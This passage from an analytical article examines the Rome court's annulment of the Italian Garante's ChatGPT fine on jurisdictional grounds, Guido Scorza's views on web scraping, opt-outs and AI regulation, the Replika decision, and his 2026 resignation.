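The Garante had read the same opinion differently. Paragraph 16 describes the questions at issue as relating "mainly" to violations that continue or recur over time. The Garante inferred that only such violations moved to the new lead authority, while completed ones stayed with the authority already handling them. On this view, Italy kept jurisdiction over the failure to report the leak, which was complete when the 72-hour deadline passed, and Ireland gained jurisdiction over the false statements that ChatGPT was still producing.

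The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The EDPB emphasised long-running violations because a company is more likely to change its establishment during one, but a completed violation can also be the subject of an open case. The relevant fact was that the Garante had not reached a final decision by 15 February 2024.

She also objected to the practical effects of the Garante's rule. Lawyers can disagree about whether a violation is complete, so companies and authorities would not know in advance who had jurisdiction. A court would have to examine the violation before deciding whether the authority had been entitled to examine it. One case could also be divided between two countries, as this one had been.

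The Garante's own decision illustrates the first of these problems. The board said the failure to inform people was complete on launch day, but treated the same failure as lasting four months when it calculated the fine. An omission that lasts for months looks very much like a continuing violation under the definition the board had adopted. The Garante could still answer that the violation, even if it was continuing, had ended long before February 2024.

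The Garante also argued that the law in force when a violation occurs should govern it. The judge considered this irrelevant, because the GDPR had not changed between the violations and the fine. The facts had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland. She added that other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland after the recognition.

Finally, she cited two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, in which the Garante's power to act had depended on a company's presence in Italy. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because she also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI in January 2024. It could not have done so lawfully if that condition applied to every foreign company.

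### Urgent measures and the limits of the ruling

The GDPR has exceptions to the lead authority's control. Another authority can handle a violation that substantially affects people only in its own country, and it may act if the lead authority declines a case. Under Article 66 it can also adopt provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures apply only in its own territory and last at most three months. The judge found that none of these exceptions applied. ChatGPT affected people across Europe, and a fine for conduct in 2022 and 2023 was neither urgent nor provisional.

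Under Article 66, the Garante kept some power over OpenAI after February 2024. In a new emergency it could still order something like the temporary limitation of 2023 for a short time, but it could not use this exception to impose a final penalty.

The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds. These included whether the GDPR applied from launch day, whether each violation had occurred, and whether the fine and campaign were proportionate. The judgment therefore neither clears OpenAI nor confirms the Garante's findings. Because the case was new and was decided on jurisdiction alone, the judge left each side to pay its own costs.

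She annulled only the 2024 decision. The case did not cover the temporary limitation or the board's conditions of April 2023, and her reasoning is of little help to anyone challenging them. She counted from the date the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's establishment, not from the date the subsidiary was incorporated, which was shortly before the temporary limitation. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explained that incorporation creates a company on paper, while an establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements.

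### Whether anyone can now judge the launch

The court's full reasoning became public on 28 May 2026. A week later Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the judge had removed the Garante's jurisdiction without showing that Ireland had gained it. In their view, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it cannot easily cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. Italy would then be unable to act, and Ireland might be unable to as well.

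The leak is their best example. OpenAI's deadline for reporting it to the Garante passed on 23 March 2023, one day before the company incorporated its Irish subsidiary. The missing campaign is also a difficult case, because the Irish authority would have to punish OpenAI for disobeying an Italian order about Italian media.

Christakis and Monga also warned that other companies could copy the sequence. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company without an EU establishment. If DeepSeek gained recognition for an EU establishment a month before the first fine, that fine and every other pending case would fail under the Rome court's reasoning. Christakis and Monga thought the law was unclear enough to justify a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

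The law firm ADVANT Nctm took a view more favourable to the court in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It agreed that the date of the final decision is a clearer test than the nature of the violation, and it described the ruling as consistent with earlier Italian case law. The firm accepted that the Garante's position had some internal logic, but it saw no gap in enforcement because the allegations remained intact and the file had only been transferred.

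The EDPB's opinion supports the firm on this point, since a new lead authority is supposed to continue the case it receives. The EDPB chose the final decision as its cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself in charge. However, guidance cannot give the Irish authority a power that the GDPR withholds, and the Rome judge did not explain which part of the GDPR would provide that power. The court had good reasons for wanting a simple rule, but it remains unsettled whether that rule moves old violations to Ireland or leaves no authority able to pursue them. ADVANT Nctm only presumed that the Irish authority would take them up.

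By 19 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, no European authority apart from the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Irish authority has intervened in other AI cases. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned current or planned conduct, and neither required the authority to punish a company for what it did before it had an Irish establishment.

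The Garante received the ruling on 19 March without the full reasoning and said it could not yet decide whether to appeal. On 4 June PPC Land still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation as possible. Scorza had left the board in January, so others would make that decision.

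## Scorza's writing and speeches on generative AI

The board's decisions give the shared reasoning of its four members, so the sources for Scorza's own views on generative AI are his writing and speeches outside the board. In 2024, while the board was still deciding whether to penalise OpenAI, he published an article on web scraping, spoke at a privacy conference and joined a panel on the EU's new AI law.

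### Why an opt-out can come too late

The article appeared in June 2024 in Agenda Digitale, an Italian online magazine on digital policy. Its title translates as "AI, it is time to defend our data from mass collection: here is how". The "mass collection" is web scraping, in which programs gather material from websites, here to train AI models. The article started an argument on the Nexa mailing list, an Italian forum on technology and society. Marzocchi (2024), in *Scorza*, quoted the disputed passage and the main reply.

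People can object to the use of their data, but Scorza wrote that those who do not object before the collection begins seem to have to settle for much less. The company can keep their data out of its chatbot's answers, but they cannot expect it to stop processing all their data. He added that, for most of the companies that had scraped the web in this way, it was already too late to object before collection. He attributed this to "limiti imposti dallo stato della tecnologia" ("limits imposed by the state of the technology").

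Scorza noted that even the remaining protection covers only the data that people have pointed out and supplied to the company. If someone asks a company to suppress her name but forgets to mention a former surname, the former surname is not covered. To get any protection, she also has to give the company accurate information about herself.

OpenAI used much the same arrangement for errors it could not correct. Scorza's argument also casts doubt on the objection tool that the board, with him present, had demanded in April 2023. OpenAI had already trained the models behind ChatGPT by then, so if Scorza was right, the tool could change their output about a person but not remove that person's data from them.

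Giulio De Petra recommended the article to the list as analytical and legally well founded. Giacomo Tesio replied that it was "tecnicamente inconsistente" (technically baseless). He wrote that nothing in the technology stops a company from removing the data of everyone who objects and training a new model on the rest, and that companies replace their models all the time for commercial reasons. He said the only obstacle is cost, and argued that the freedom to run a business does not include a right to make a profit. He accused AI companies of exploiting the ignorance of computing among people like Scorza.

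Tesio is right that retraining is possible, but he makes it sound easier than it is. The company would first have to find the data, and the web may contain thousands of copies of a text about someone, some without the person's full name. It could hardly retrain a large model after every objection, but it could collect the objections and apply them to the next model, which it was going to train anyway. The disputed passage leaves out that a late opt-out can still work for the next model, even though it fails for the existing one.

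The GDPR partly supports Tesio on cost, because it lets companies consider expense when they design data protection into a product. But the right to object has no exception for expense. If a person objects, a company that relies on legitimate interest must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Scorza described what companies could do at the time, but that does not determine what the law requires.

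Another contributor, Maurizio Lana, concluded that the mass collection of data so far was unlawful but irreversible, and hard to punish. Tesio disagreed with that too. He wrote that companies could delete the data and everything they had made from it within minutes. The Garante's board never tried to make OpenAI do this. Tesio also wrote that the Garante could cut off part of the supply of data by penalising Italian organisations that unlawfully passed people's data to the large technology companies.

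### Public data and the right to refuse

In July 2024 Scorza spoke in a personal capacity at the annual conference of Privacy Laws & Business, a British publisher. He said that companies should not use data to train algorithms merely because it is publicly available online. He added, "At least data subjects must have an easy and effective way to opt-out." He admitted this would be difficult in practice.

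Under the first position, a company could not train on a newspaper archive or a public profile merely because it had been published, while under the second it could go ahead unless people objected. Scorza seems to have preferred the first and regarded the second as the minimum that people should get.

The first also goes further than the board's decisions on ChatGPT, since the board never ruled out legitimate interest as a basis for training. Scorza was giving his own opinion, not the Garante's position.

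In his June article, Scorza explains why the opt-out would be difficult. It works fully only if people opt out before their data is collected, so they need to know in advance which companies are about to scrape pages that mention them. A person who has never used ChatGPT has no account through which OpenAI could warn them. Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts was an easier case because the company could contact its own users first.

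Scorza also said that the Garante would try to act as fast as possible on AI, and that this sometimes meant making mistakes. Critics of the 2023 suspension had accused the authority of haste, so this was a partial concession to them in general terms, though he did not call the suspension a mistake. He described doing business and innovating as fundamental rights and warned against putting one right ahead of another. Tesio had rejected this framing a few days earlier because he thought companies had invented the conflict between innovation and fundamental rights to save money.

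### The Garante's advice to websites

The Garante had already published guidance on scraping, *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa*, in May 2024, after an inquiry opened in December 2023. The guidance is for website and platform operators, not AI companies. These operators have their own duties, because anyone who publishes personal data needs a legal basis and a specific purpose. For example, a public body may have to publish the results of a tender, and a newspaper may name people in its reporting.

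The Garante's *Provvedimento 20 maggio 2024* (2024), the decision behind the guidance, states that such purposes normally differ from building open databases that others can use to train AI. Scorza made a similar point in July, but the Garante did not draw his conclusion from it. In the guidance, it wrote that the lawfulness of scraping depends on the competing rights in each case and cannot be assessed purely in theory. It had previously found scraping unlawful in specific cases, including that of the facial recognition company Clearview.

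The guidance suggests several precautions, which each operator can choose to take or not:

| Precaution | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Areas for registered users | Takes data out of public view | The site must not demand unnecessary data at registration |
| A ban on scraping in the terms of service | Lets the operator sue for breach of contract | Works only after the scraping has happened |
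| Monitoring traffic and limiting requests | Reveals unusual flows of data and slows mass downloads | Protects personal data only indirectly |
| Tests that only humans can pass, or text inside images | Makes automated copying harder | Text in images also stops ordinary users from copying it |
| Instructions in a robots.txt file | Tells named scraping programs to stay away | Depends on the scraper's willingness to comply |

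Website operators have used robots.txt files since 1994, originally to control how search engines index their pages. By 2024 an operator could also use one to turn away GPTBot, the program that OpenAI said it used to gather training data. But the Garante pointed out that a site that turned away only GPTBot could still end up in OpenAI's training data through Common Crawl, which collects pages for many purposes with its own program. AI developers often train on Common Crawl's archive.

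The precautions take effect before the data leaves the site, which is when Scorza thought protection had to begin. But they leave the choice to the site's operator, and Scorza wanted individuals to be able to refuse. A man named in a local newspaper cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt file, and the newspaper may have no reason to do it for him. The Garante acknowledged that no technique would stop all scraping. It also wrote that generative AI brings society benefits that no one can deny or diminish.

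### The AI Act and the trouble with certificates

At Ital-IA 2024, an Italian conference on AI, Scorza discussed the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that places stricter duties on riskier AI systems. *AI Act* (2024), a summary by CINI, the Italian universities' computing consortium, paraphrases what he and the other speakers said.

Scorza was sceptical about certifying AI systems. He said that certification under the GDPR had proved complicated and ineffective, and that companies often need to launch a product faster than a certification process allows. Technical rules can also become obsolete soon after they take effect. He preferred to rely on accountability, as the GDPR does. He also worried that small firms, unlike large ones, may lack the money to comply or be unable to find qualified staff, and so may end up operating outside the law.

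Gabriele Mazzini, whom the summary calls the "architect" of the AI Act, answered that regulators might be able to adapt the system they use for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration had been looking since 2017 at how to approve products that keep changing as they learn. Scorza later replied that medical devices have relatively few manufacturers, whereas AI has no clear boundaries and a great many organisations could produce it. His point about the number of producers is a good one, but it does not show that certification would fail for a small group of especially risky systems.

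Scorza did not think good drafting would solve the problem either. He called the GDPR a model of European regulation but said that, after his four years on the board, many of its provisions were still not applied. He gave the example of the one-stop-shop, where European authorities made decisions too slowly to keep up with the technology. He suggested a short set of basic principles, with regulators working day to day on rules to guide the market.

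Paolo Atzeni, who spoke for Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, also wanted flexible law, but he thought the AI Act's risk-based design already provided some flexibility. Scorza's approach would give regulators more freedom to respond to new products but leave companies less sure what they had to do. The ChatGPT case shows this difficulty, and the fine shows how accountability can turn into paperwork.

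### Who should supervise AI in Italy

The panel took place soon after the Italian government sent an AI bill to parliament. According to Atzeni, the bill gave supervision to two government bodies, his own agency and the Agency for Digital Italy (AGID), which runs digital policy for the public administration.

Scorza began by reading out a recent statement by the prime minister that AI gives less democratic systems an additional advantage, because they have more data to process where people have no right to privacy. He praised her for understanding the link between data protection and democracy, then used that link to argue for a clear separation between promoting AI and protecting people from it. He thought this separation mattered most where the government itself uses AI. He also thought it difficult for an agency funded by the government to supervise the government independently.

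Massimiliano Pucciarelli of AGID was less worried and expected the authorities to keep cooperating well whichever of them parliament chose. Scorza had an institutional interest in that choice, since a data protection authority was an obvious alternative. His concern was still reasonable, because an agency that helps ministries adopt AI may be slow to find fault with the results. But public funding cannot be the only test of independence, since the Garante also receives public money. Its independence rests more on the fact that parliament elects its board and ministers cannot give it orders.

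On 2 August 2024 the board gave the government its formal opinion on a version of the bill. The Garante's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024) lists Scorza among the members present. The bill became law as *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which requires developers to respect human autonomy and ensure that people can oversee AI systems and intervene. The law kept the two government agencies as Italy's AI authorities, so Scorza's argument for independent supervision did not prevail.

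### The Replika case

Scorza had a larger formal role in the case against Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka, than in the ChatGPT fine. Replika lets users create a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante blocked it on 2 February 2023, eight weeks before it acted against ChatGPT. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites detailed press reports of tests that had revealed risks to children and emotionally fragile people, while the ChatGPT order cited nothing comparable.

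The board completed the Replika case on 10 April 2025, with Scorza as rapporteur. According to *AI*, the EDPB's summary of the decision, Luka had identified no legal basis for its data processing before the block, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Both findings resemble those against OpenAI. In a press release, *AI*, the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the chatbot. Luka challenged the decision in court.

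As rapporteur, Scorza would have known the case well, but the whole board made the decision, so it cannot be read as his personal view of companion chatbots.

### The resignation of January 2026

Scorza resigned in January 2026. Rome prosecutors were investigating all four board members for alleged embezzlement and corruption, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*, and Scorza denied any responsibility. The investigation was still open on 10 June 2026, according to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026). By then, Italy's Court of Auditors had separately challenged about €11,000 of the board's 2021 spending, and the members had not yet presented their defence.

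In *#cosedaexgarante*, a post on his website, Scorza gave public trust as his reason for resigning. Until the day before, he had said he would stay. He wrote that Italy needed an authority with "autorevolezza", or standing that earns respect, and that people had to be able to see it. He called privacy a fragile right because the weakest know little of its value and the most powerful dislike it. An authority that had lost public trust could hardly protect such a right, so he considered his resignation necessary for the institution, though unjust to him.

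He described the investigations by journalists and prosecutors as legitimate and valuable, but complained that they could do so much damage to an independent authority before anyone had established individual responsibility. He blamed sensational reporting, attention-seeking politicians, the public and social network algorithms, which in his view amplify the most radical messages at the expense of more measured ones. He ended the post by promising to stay on the side of rights, freedoms and democracy in a different role.
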